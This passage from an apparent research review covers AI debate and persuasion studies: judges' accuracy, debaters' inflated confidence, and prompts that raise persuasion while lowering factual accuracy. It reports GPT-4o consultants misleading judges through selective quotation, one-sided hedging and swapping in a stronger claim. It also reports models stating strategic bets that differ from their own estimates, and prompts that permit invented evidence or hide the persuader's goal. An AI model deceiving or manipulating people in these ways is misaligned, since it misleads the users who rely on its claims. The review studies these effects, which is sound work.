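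$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of +110.7, Claude +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. The ratings predict that o3 would beat Gemini about 76% of the time, and it won 80% of their debates.

The researchers also gave each model separate ratings for arguing for and against its beliefs. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their beliefs, but the models that benefited most differed between debate formats. Gemini's rating was much lower when it argued against its beliefs in simultaneous debates, but the difference was fairly small when the debaters took turns.

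The models also won more often in consultancies when they defended their beliefs. This result combines consultancies where the model chose its side with those where the side was assigned, grouped by whether the model believed the side it defended. The researchers leave open whether choosing a side has a separate effect.

GPT-5-chat then compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without being told which was which. It chose the argument against the model's belief more often for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It chose that argument as the less attacking one 46.38% of the time, so the models were slightly more aggressive when arguing against their beliefs.

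Even small differences could have produced these small p-values, because GPT-5-chat made 1,740 comparisons per criterion (145 questions, four models and three pairs for each). With that many, a preference of 55% to 45% is enough for p < 0.0001.

Arguments against a model's beliefs got better ratings but lost more debates, which still seems odd. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying. Lying takes mental effort, and liars often tell longer and more elaborate stories, which may come across as better arguments. They say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems. The word limit also left little room for longer stories, and a debater who defends one side of an open question as part of a game isn't really lying.

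The judge's own views could explain the wins more simply. In simultaneous debates, Haiku picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, no matter which models were debating. The figure was 85.9% when debaters took turns and 77.7% in consultancies. Suppose Haiku shares a debater's belief on 80% of the questions and sticks to its own view 85% of the time. A debater defending its belief would then win 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15%, or 71% of debates, even if its arguments made no difference.

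The 80% figure is invented, because Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs. But the models may well agree on most questions. One scenario asks whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and Haiku and the debaters presumably all answer no.

The bribe example also suggests why arguments against a belief might get better ratings. A speech in favour of taking the bribe needs reasons and examples, while a speech against it can just state the obvious. GPT-5-chat may well choose the speech in favour when asked which uses more evidence, even though Haiku will still reject the bribe when asked what the right thing to do is. These results would be consistent, because the two models answered different questions.

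The imaginary judge may also have contributed. The debaters' opening prompts described a judge who disagreed with the model's belief, while Haiku's prompt told it to be objective. A model was therefore writing for a hostile audience when it defended its belief and a friendly one when it argued against it. Arguments written for a hostile audience may contain more concessions, which could make them less clear.

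A good test would use questions on which two models hold opposite beliefs, so that each position could be defended by a model that believes it and by one that doesn't. If believing a position makes a model more persuasive, each model should do better with the position it believes, after adjusting for its general skill. If the position itself explains the results, belief should make no difference. Until someone runs this test, the best explanation seems to be the judge's views and the extra work needed to defend an unusual position, because they account for both the wins and the ratings.

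The judge's views may also explain why, when debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the second speaker, who gets an extra chance to attack and the last word. But the first speaker always chose its side after reading about the unsympathetic judge, and the second got the other side. If the first speaker often gave up the position that Haiku favoured, the second could have won with that position whatever the speaking order. Kenton and colleagues, who assigned the sides, found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debates with and without turn-taking.

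### When debaters drift towards the same answer

Two debaters assigned opposite sides won't necessarily disagree. Carro and colleagues (2026) used pairs of factual statements about ten scientific and technological topics. They required each debater to defend its statement and to base its arguments on a broader belief. They thought that without this rule, models trained to be truthful might exploit ambiguous wording and express the same view in different words.

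One example concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it focused on exploratory research. A debater defending the false statement could admit that supersonic aircraft were already flying and still claim that the policy focused on research. The rule prevents this by making the debater argue from the false belief that supersonic aircraft never existed.

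The need for such a rule suggests that instructing a truthful model to defend a side has limited effect, since the model may technically comply while staying close to the facts. But the rule also forces the debater on the false side to defend a larger falsehood, so a count of false claims in these transcripts will partly measure the effect of the rule.

The experiments had 507 human judges, about half of whom began with the wrong broader belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower, which left it more room to improve. The consultants also had assigned sides, so the objection about forced advocacy applies to this comparison too.

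Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

### Do debaters believe they will win?

An assigned side may also affect how confident a model says it is. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates in which ten models argued assigned sides of six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

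The average bet was 72.92% after the opening speech, when the models had not yet seen their opponents' arguments. It rose to 77.67% after the rebuttal and 83.26% after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

These bets must be too high on average, whoever deserved to win. Only one side can win a debate, so the two opponents' chances, $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ in debate $i$, add up to 100%. Over $N$ debates, well-calibrated bets should therefore satisfy

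$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^A+p_i^B\right)\approx 50\%.$$

A single bet of 80% may be reasonable if the motion favours that side, but then the opponent should bet about 20%. This argument doesn't depend on verdicts, which is useful because the AI judges in this study often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, which rules out any real difference in ability. They told the models that their opponents were equally capable. In one version, they added that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. In another, each debater could see the other's bets.

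| Set-up | Bet after opening | Bet after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.92% | 83.26% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.08% | 75.20% |
| Copies told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.00% | 57.08% |
| Copies that can see each other's bets | 63.50% | 74.15% |

The bets may be the models' honest estimates, or the models may be playing the part of a confident advocate. The figures in the table suggest that the bets are at least not very stable beliefs, since telling the models that their chance was 50% brought the average opening bet to exactly 50%. o3-mini bet 50 every time, but it may have just repeated the number from the prompt, which wouldn't show that it had assessed its chances any better.

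When Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to consider explicitly why the opponent could win, the average bet rose only 3.05 points over the debate, from 67.03% to 70.08%. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled opponent, which was really another copy of the same model, left the opening bet at about 64% but reduced the later rise to 6.7 points.

The models' opening bets were almost the same whether or not their opponents could see the bets, which suggests that the models weren't bluffing to impress their opponents. A model may still stay in character when it writes privately, because its role and its goal of winning are the same.

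The models' private reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Only 40% to 50% of the explanations contained a numerical estimate. Among those that did, the estimate differed from the bet in 9.4% of cases when different models debated, and in 20.4% when copies of the same model could see each other's bets. In some examples, a model explicitly wrote that it was choosing a strategic bet that differed from its real estimate. Such cases look like performance, but they were a minority.

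Debate may not be the main cause of the models' high confidence, since they often state high confidence on ordinary factual questions too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters, who put their own chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The rise in confidence during a debate is harder to attribute to a general habit of giving high numbers, but it could come from being assigned a side, from the goal of winning, or from writing three speeches in favour of one position.

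To help separate belief from performance, researchers could show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, without giving it a role, and ask for the chance that a named side will win. If it puts each side near 50% on average while both debaters claim 75%, taking part in the debate must have inflated the debaters' estimates. If it gives 75% to whichever side the question names, the model has a broader tendency to state high probabilities. Letting some debaters choose their sides would then show how much of the remaining inflation comes from being assigned a side.

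### Separating a lawyer's partisanship from a lawyer's expertise

The word "lawyer" in a prompt can mean an advocate, who argues the client's case in court, or an adviser, who tells the client how strong the case is, including its weaknesses. The prompt "You are a lawyer. Argue that the tenant may withhold rent" assigns both a legal role and a side, so either could cause a drop in hedging.

Four prompts are enough to separate them:

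| | Neutral advice | Assigned side |
|---|---|---|
| No role | "May the tenant withhold rent?" | "Argue that the tenant may withhold rent." |
| Lawyer | "You are a lawyer. May the tenant withhold rent?" | "You are a lawyer. Argue that the tenant may withhold rent." |

Let $H$ be the share of sentences that contain a hedge, with $L$ for the lawyer role, $0$ for no role, $N$ for neutral advice and $S$ for an assigned side. The effect of the role alone is $H_{L,N}-H_{0,N}$, and the effect of the assigned side alone is $H_{0,S}-H_{0,N}$. The interaction,

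$$(H_{L,S}-H_{L,N})-(H_{0,S}-H_{0,N}),$$

shows whether an assigned side changes a lawyer's hedging more than it changes that of a model without a role.

As an invented example, suppose a model hedges 30% of sentences in its plain answer, 35% in the lawyer's advice, 15% in the argument without a role and 5% in the lawyer's argument. The role alone adds 5 points of hedging and the assigned side alone removes 15. Together they remove 25, an interaction of −15 beyond their separate effects. The lawyer role increases hedging in advice and reduces it in argument. An experimenter who compared only the plain answer with the lawyer's argument would see the 25-point drop and might wrongly conclude that legal expertise makes a model overconfident.

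Half of the assigned-side prompts should ask for the landlord's case instead, since the law may favour one party. All four prompts should have the same rules on length and tone, so that the effect of an instruction to sound assertive isn't mistaken for an effect of partisanship. Besides counting hedges, the researchers should check for omissions, because an advocate can mislead by leaving things out. For instance, if the tenant must give notice before withholding rent, they should check whether each response says so.

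## What transcripts of debates and consultancies show about rhetorical tactics

Transcripts can show tactics that a count of hedges would miss, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact. Debate prompts often include instructions for the behaviour that researchers then observe, so it helps to read the prompts before the transcripts.

### What the prompts tell models to do

Michael and colleagues wrote prompts for arguments about short stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o argue about whether claims on COVID-19 were true and gave it web pages to cite, some of which contained misinformation.

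| Instruction | Michael and colleagues, both roles | Rahman and colleagues, debater | Rahman and colleagues, consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning and honesty | Convince the judge; nothing on whether honesty comes second | Winning comes before "absolute honesty" | Winning comes before "absolute honesty" |
| Evidence | Support every statement; a misquotation means disqualification | Use verifiable facts, statistics and expert opinions; misrepresenting evidence costs points | Interpret evidence to support the assigned side |
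| Tone | Casual and direct | "Scholarly yet assertive" | Persuasive, with emotional resonance where appropriate |
| The other side | Take every chance to point out flaws | Expose the opponent's logical flaws | Keep in mind that it is important not to concede |
| Repetition | Never reuse a quotation | Prefer new sources; no closing summary | Prefer new sources; no closing summary |

Michael and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to waste words trying to "sound" smart or like a formal debater. They presumably expected that style, or had seen it in early tests. Their prompt included two complete sessions by student participants as examples of how to write, so GPT-4 may have copied some of its habits from them.

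Prasad and Nguyen's debate prompt ranks specific statistics as the strongest evidence. If a model given this prompt fills its speech with figures, that instruction is a better explanation than the word "debate". Such an instruction could also encourage a model without sources to make specific claims it can't support.

Different studies may find similar tactics because their prompts share wording. Rahman and colleagues say their prompts closely resemble those of Khan, Michael, Kenton and their colleagues, and both Rahman's and Kenton's teams use the phrase "scholarly yet assertive". Rahman and colleagues' debate and consultancy formats differ in more than whether there is an opponent. Their prompts call the debater an "expert debater" and the consultant a "fact-checker", and only the consultant's prompt mentions emotion.

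### Human debaters and GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of a university debate team. They ran 413 sessions, all with human judges.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | Share of quoted text that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | 2% |
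| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | 26% |

Judges were significantly more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a 2023 model.

GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant defended it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They made more mistakes when GPT-4 defended the right answer, choosing the wrong one 26% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies gave GPT-4 away, while judges who never caught it lying could still suspect it. They also think that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a weak deceiver.

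In feedback sessions, participants shared ways to tell when GPT-4 was misleading them. They recommended asking it to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, because its responses often revealed the truth. They also learned to distrust arguments with few or irrelevant quotations.

Human consultants quoted slightly more than human debaters. Michael and colleagues explain that a judge has little reason to trust a lone consultant's claims, whereas in a debate a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it. But the participants also advised judges to demand plenty of evidence from consultants, so some of the extra quotation may be a response to judges' requests.

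### Why the judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the causes, with more than one tag allowed per session. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in only 8% of these sessions in each format.

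These percentages are based on few sessions. The accuracy figures imply about 25 mistaken consultancies and 24 mistaken debates, so 52% is about 13 sessions and 8% is two. The low figure for rhetoric also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. In 24% of the consultancies and 29% of the debates, they found that the dishonest side had appealed to one of the judge's false intuitions, which is arguably also a rhetorical tactic.

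The annotators tagged only sessions where the judge got the answer wrong, so the analysis can't show how often a tactic works. Dishonest consultants may hide evidence just as often in sessions where the judge gets the answer right. The annotators also knew which side was right and how each session had ended, which makes it easier to see an omission as the cause of a mistake.

### One question in four formats

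Michael and colleagues published transcripts for one question in all four formats. They describe their selection as cherry-picked, so the transcripts can illustrate tactics but not show how common those tactics are.

In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to Cuban agents in Stockholm. The question is why. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. He leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and they are arrested and complain that a Russian framed them. But he also tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", which seems to support the wrong answer.

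The two GPT-4 debaters argued as follows.

| Feature | Debater with the right answer | Debater with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Writes that Pashkov's remark "could be interpreted as" a distraction, and finishes with what his aim "seems to be" | Writes that the remark "explicitly" shows his intention, and finishes with a flat statement of his motive |
| Concession | Grants that trouble for the Americans "might be one outcome" | Grants that Pashkov framed the Cubans, but counts this as more trouble for the Americans |
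| Selective quotation | Never quotes the Cubans' complaint | Never quotes the complaint, and claims that the text has no explicit evidence of mere scapegoating |
| Appeals to authority | None outside the story | None outside the story |
| Attacks on the opponent | "I respect Debater B's interpretation" | "I acknowledge Debater A's point" |

The debater with the wrong answer sounded more certain, perhaps because the remark favours its side when read literally. It also cited the arrest of two Cubans in Stockholm as trouble "near the U.S." Its opponent should have objected that Stockholm is not near the U.S., but never did. The judge called the debate circular and ended it with 65% confidence in the right answer.

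The debater arguing for the right answer also hedged where it could have stated a fact. When the judge asked about Pashkov's plans, it wrote that the text didn't explicitly define them, but the story includes an order for him to switch places with an American colonel and find out what the Americans are up to. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant on the same question, it described his plans in detail. A careful-sounding hedge can therefore make an answer less accurate.

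A consultant defending the right answer could also argue badly. The GPT-4 consultant cited Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States as strong evidence that he did not want to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge still finished 99% sure of the right answer.

The human consultant, who argued for the wrong answer, was better at selective quotation. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant quoted the Cubans' arrest and the discovery of the weapons but stopped just before their complaint, claiming to have run out of quotation space. In the same speech, the consultant described the passage as something an opponent might try to "spin". After eleven speeches, the judge put 60% on the wrong answer but suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence.

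In a consultancy on a different story, a judge exposed the same tactic. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body altered for life on another planet. The consultant, who was defending the answer "superhuman powers", quoted a line about the greater advantages of such bodies on stranger planets. The consultant left out the next lines, in which few people volunteer even for high pay, so a law lets convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. The interface numbered each quotation's position in the story, so the judge could ask for the missing text. This eventually led the judge to the right answer, but Michael and colleagues say this was atypical for consultancies.

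In both cases, the misleading quotations were genuine. A check that only compares quotations with the source text would have passed them.

### A consultant that hedged the opposing evidence

In one of Rahman and colleagues' sample transcripts, GPT-4o misleads a judge with careful language. As the consultant, it had to argue that a true claim was false. The claim was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The judge first called the claim true with a confidence of 75 out of 100, but ended by calling it false with a confidence of 100.

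The consultant mostly argued against a stronger claim than the original. It denied that air conditioning was a "primary transmission route", and later that it was a proven way for infectious droplets to travel "over significant distances". Both denials could be correct even if the original claim was true.

The consultant also admitted that a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou supported the other side. But it wrote only that the study "suggested" that air conditioning "might have facilitated" transmission, then stated without hedging that the direction of the airflow was responsible, "not the air conditioning itself". Researchers who only count hedges would record these as caution, so they should also note which side's claims each hedge weakens.

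The consultant also appealed to authority. It cited the World Health Organization and unnamed experts, and supported a claim about virus traces in ventilation systems with what looked like a company blog post. When the judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that could contain the virus, the consultant agreed that they can but said this doesn't "inherently" mean they spread infectious droplets. The judge wrote that this was good to hear.

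In another sample, the consultant argued the correct side of a claim about eye protection. In its opening speech, it cited specific figures, including a fall in the risk of infection from 16% to 5.5% in a review published in *The Lancet*. The consultant in the air-conditioning session gave no comparable figures, but the two sessions concern different claims, so the difference may only reflect the evidence available for each.

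### How often GPT-4o used each tactic

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies.

The average for consultancy combines two large, opposite effects. In Rahman and colleagues' results, combined across groups, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from about 61% to 37% when it was wrong. GPT-4o was therefore much better at misleading these judges than GPT-4 had been at misleading Michael and colleagues' judges. This may be partly because the model was newer, but Rahman and colleagues' judges were also less practised, often had opinions on the topic, and faced a consultant that could cite misinformation.

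Debate's advantage may be partly due to the choice of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then selected 51 of the judges for the debates, giving priority to those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then, although their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how prominent each rhetorical tactic was in the arguments. The table gives the share of cases in which they detected each tactic. Each range covers sessions with sceptical and mainstream judges.

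| Tactic | Consultant with the wrong answer | Consultant with the right answer | Debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing facts that contradict a claim | 43–48% | 52–56% | 67% |
| Offering another explanation | 30–35% | 25–29% | 23–27% |
| Urging the judge to question the evidence | 20–23% | 15% | 25–28% |
| Warning of harm | 6–10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 1–2% | 0–3% | 7–8% |

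Consultants with the wrong answer cited contradicting facts less often and urged the judge to question the evidence more often. This makes sense, because raising doubts about good evidence is easier than finding facts that contradict it. But each of the four groups of consultancies had only about 110 sessions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Debaters cited contradicting facts more often than consultants did, but they had an opponent to contradict and instructions to do so. Models didn't always use the tactics their prompts encouraged. The raters rarely found debaters pointing out fallacies, even though the prompt offered points for exposing logical flaws. Emotional tactics such as building rapport or encouraging empathy were also rare, even in consultancies, where the prompt invited emotional resonance.

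The ratings have some weaknesses. The list of tactics comes from research on talking people out of conspiracy theories, but Rahman and colleagues applied it to speeches that sometimes defended misinformation. The two raters agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.68, and one was the model that wrote the speeches.

In a separate experiment, AI judges played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. In one condition, the debaters received a description of the judge and an instruction to use it to their advantage. The judges were about equally accurate with this description (78.5%) and without it (77.3%). The debaters may still have adapted to the judge, since accuracy could stay the same if both sides did so equally well.

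### Evidence prepared by students and by a GPT-4 model

Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, compared a model with college debaters at an earlier stage, preparing evidence. American policy debaters make "cards" from published sources by underlining the key points, highlighting the words to read aloud, and writing a "tag" that sums up the argument. The researchers had a GPT-4 model (the paper variously names GPT-4, ChatGPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) make new cards from the source texts of 30 student cards on one topic.

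Each card received a score from 0 to 2 for credibility, emotional appeal and logic. The only significant difference was in logic, where the students' cards scored higher (p < 0.001). The credibility scores were almost certain to match, because the scale rates the source and both sets of cards used the same sources.

| Feature | Students' cards | Model's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an expert | 70% | 67% |
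| Cites an organisation | 30% | 40% |
| Stresses a threat | 37% | 40% |
| Appeals to empathy or shared values | 20% | 17% |
| States accepted facts | 20% | 47% |
| Reasons from cause to effect | 97% | 37% |
| Uses statistics | 17% | 17% |

The largest gap is in reasoning from cause to effect, but length may explain much of it. The model's passages for reading aloud averaged 24.3 words, while the students' averaged 67.4. A chain of causes is hard to fit into 24 words, and Wu and colleagues had included target lengths in the prompt.

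The raters may also have recognised the model's cards. Wu and colleagues report no blinding, and the model's tags averaged 70.7 words against the students' 15.7, a difference that would be obvious even without labels. The logic scale also covers whether the summary is accurate and whether the evidence supports the debate topic, so a student could score higher for knowing what a debate card is for.

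The similar figures for experts, threats and statistics suggest that the model selected such material about as often as students did. They don't show that it would invent such material, since it worked from a supplied text. They also don't show what the debate task changed, because the researchers never asked the model for a neutral summary of the same sources.

### Comparing tactics with the instructions

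The transcripts contain tactics that the prompts required, allowed and forbade.

| Tactic | Example | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Holding on to the assigned answer | Both GPT-4 debaters on the Pashkov story | Required |
| Conceding a minor point | GPT-4's "might be one outcome" | Allowed |
| Appealing to authority | GPT-4o citing the World Health Organization | Encouraged, through the use of cited sources |
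| Replacing the claim with a stronger one | GPT-4o on air conditioning | Not mentioned |
| Hedging only the opposing evidence | GPT-4o on air conditioning | Not mentioned, but close to "interpret evidence to support your position" |
| Repeating a quotation | The GPT-4 debater with the wrong answer, in all seven speeches | Forbidden |
| Ending with a summary | GPT-4o on air conditioning, in all three speeches | Forbidden |

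The prompts forbade some of these tactics, so the models weren't following instructions when they used them. The closing summaries, each beginning "In summary", look more like a habit of the default assistant than a feature of debate or consultancy. GPT-4's politeness towards its opponent may be another such habit. Michael and colleagues told it to point out flaws at every chance, but judges rated how well it engaged with the other side's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

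Tactics that no instruction mentions are harder to explain. Replacing the claim with a stronger one could be a way to win when the evidence is unfavourable, or GPT-4o might do it even when it isn't assigned a side. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-4o the same sources and asking, without assigning a side, whether air conditioning has been shown to carry the virus. If the answer still shifts to whether air conditioning is a major route of infection, the assigned side didn't cause the shift. The people rating the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced each one or what the correct answer is.

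## Trials in which people are persuaded by models given different instructions

Transcripts show which tactics a model uses, but not which ones work on people. In a persuasion trial, a model argues for an assigned side and researchers measure how far a person's opinion moves. If they choose the model's instruction at random for each conversation, a difference in average opinion between groups must come from the instruction or from chance. To learn how the instruction affects accuracy, they also have to check the model's claims.

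### Four prompts in 2024

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims. The claims concerned topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. The models wrote under four prompts:

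- The "compelling case" prompt asked for an argument that would convince a reader who was undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- The "role-playing expert" prompt told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and to mix appeals to emotion, logic and character.
- The "logical reasoning" prompt asked for convincing logic.
- The "deceptive" prompt let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

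The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Anthropic suggests that readers may accept information without verifying it. Logic and evidence persuaded people more than the rhetorical and emotional language of a model cast as an expert in rhetoric.

But the deceptive prompt differs from the logical one both in permitting invention and in drawing attention to facts, statistics and sources. Readers may have responded to the presence of evidence, whether or not it was false. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the deceptive prompt with one that asks for evidence without permitting invention, and check whether the claims are true.

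### Eight strategies for the same goal

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political positions, for example that the police should be able to use live facial recognition in public. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. A control group talked to a model about something neutral, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

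In every persuasive prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model a side and told it to persuade the user without revealing this goal. They then added one of eight strategies at random. The supplement to the published version contains the full wording.

| Strategy | Main instructions |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can |
| Information | Lead with evidence and research findings, focus on facts that are new to the user, cite specific studies |
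| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views first, then offer evidence or anecdotes |
| Storytelling | Tell an emotional story about someone the model "spoke to recently" online |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's own values |
| Norms | Show that people like the user support the position |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument, rebut objections, behave like a professional advocate |
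| Mega | Mix any of the strategies above |

The basic prompt, which only told the model to be persuasive, moved opinion by 8.34 points. The information prompt moved it by 10.60 points, 27% more. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

The information prompt was the most persuasive, but not because it led to longer conversations. In the third experiment, when the model knew nothing about the user, it sent an average of 6.7 messages under the information prompt, 6.9 under the basic prompt and 8.0 under deep canvassing. Giving the models personal details about the user increased persuasion by only 0.43 points, much less than the choice of strategy did.

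Since the side and the goal stay the same, the trial isolates the effect of strategy better than most debate experiments do. But the basic prompt is a slightly uneven baseline, because the other seven also give the model the role of a canvasser. The debate prompt contains a list of more than a dozen rhetorical elements, including appeals to authority and national greatness, and a request for "knock-down arguments", so it doesn't test the effect of the word "debate" alone.

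Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Strategies that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The strategies also differ in other ways, so the number of claims may not fully explain the differences in persuasion.

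### How a request for facts can produce false ones

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted a rating above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims passed. In the most persuasive models, the information prompt lowered the share considerably:

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
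| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

If a model makes $n$ claims and a share $a$ of them is accurate, the number of false claims is

$$F=n(1-a).$$

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, false claims would rise from $10\times 0.22=2.2$ per conversation under the other prompts to $25\times 0.38=9.5$ under the information prompt. At an unchanged accuracy of 78%, 25 claims would have included 5.5 false ones, so a little under half of the increase comes from making more claims and the rest from lower accuracy. True claims also roughly double, from 7.8 to 15.5.

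If the first 10 claims are as accurate as before, only about half of the other 15 are accurate. Accuracy probably falls partly because the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. The model is prompted to give information that the user is unlikely to know, and it probably recalls obscure studies less reliably than famous ones. The facts must also favour its assigned side, and there may not be 25 good ones.

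The prompt's wording also adds to the pressure to make specific claims, since it calls for data points, specific studies and an authoritative presentation but includes no instruction to leave out what the model isn't sure of. "Crime fell after the cameras went up" may be true even when "crime fell by 34%" is false. The unsupported details that came with role prompts follow a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

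Some of the fall may come from the measurement, because a checker that searches the web could rate an obscure true claim too low when it can't find the source. Professional fact-checkers' ratings correlated well with the checker's (0.84), but they covered only 198 messages, all from the older version of GPT-4o. The measure also misses inventions that no fact-checker can verify, such as the conversation with a stranger that the storytelling prompt practically requires the model to make up.

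A more serious gap is that every model discussing politics in these trials was trying to persuade. The control conversations were about other subjects, so nobody knows how accurate the same models would have been if asked to explain facial recognition neutrally. The trials show that asking for facts makes a persuasive model less accurate, but not how the instruction to persuade affects accuracy by itself. Researchers could test this by prompting the models for a balanced briefing with 25 statistics. If accuracy also fell to 62%, the demand for so many specifics would explain the drop, rather than the advocacy.

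Accuracy also varied with the model version, not just the prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. As far as outsiders can tell, the two versions differ only in the developer's post-training.

### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

False claims could be a cause of the persuasion or a by-product of making many claims. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some copies of Llama 3.1 405B a prompt similar to Anthropic's deceptive one. It cast the model as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and told it to make up evidence wherever this would persuade better than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157).

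This favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak. A model with full permission to lie produced hardly more falsehoods than one without it, so the result is little evidence of how many more falsehoods would affect persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their experimental conditions and found that those with more false claims were not more persuasive, after adjusting for the total number of claims.

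The two findings on deception are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. In 2024, the deceptive prompt competed with prompts that did not ask for statistics or sources, and won. In 2025, it competed with a prompt that asked for plenty of both, and gained nothing. What helps seems to be having a lot of specific evidence, and permission to invent is only one way to get it. (The formats also differ. In the 2025 trials, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message of 200 words.)

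### Models against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. In its three studies of opinion, every model received the information prompt, so the results can't be used to rank prompts, but they add evidence on why that prompt works.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

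The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points, which put the models level with debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the result can't show which mattered.

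Whether the claims were true seems to have made little difference to the people reading them. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

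However, accuracy varied widely between models given the same type of prompt. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on the model as well as the instruction.

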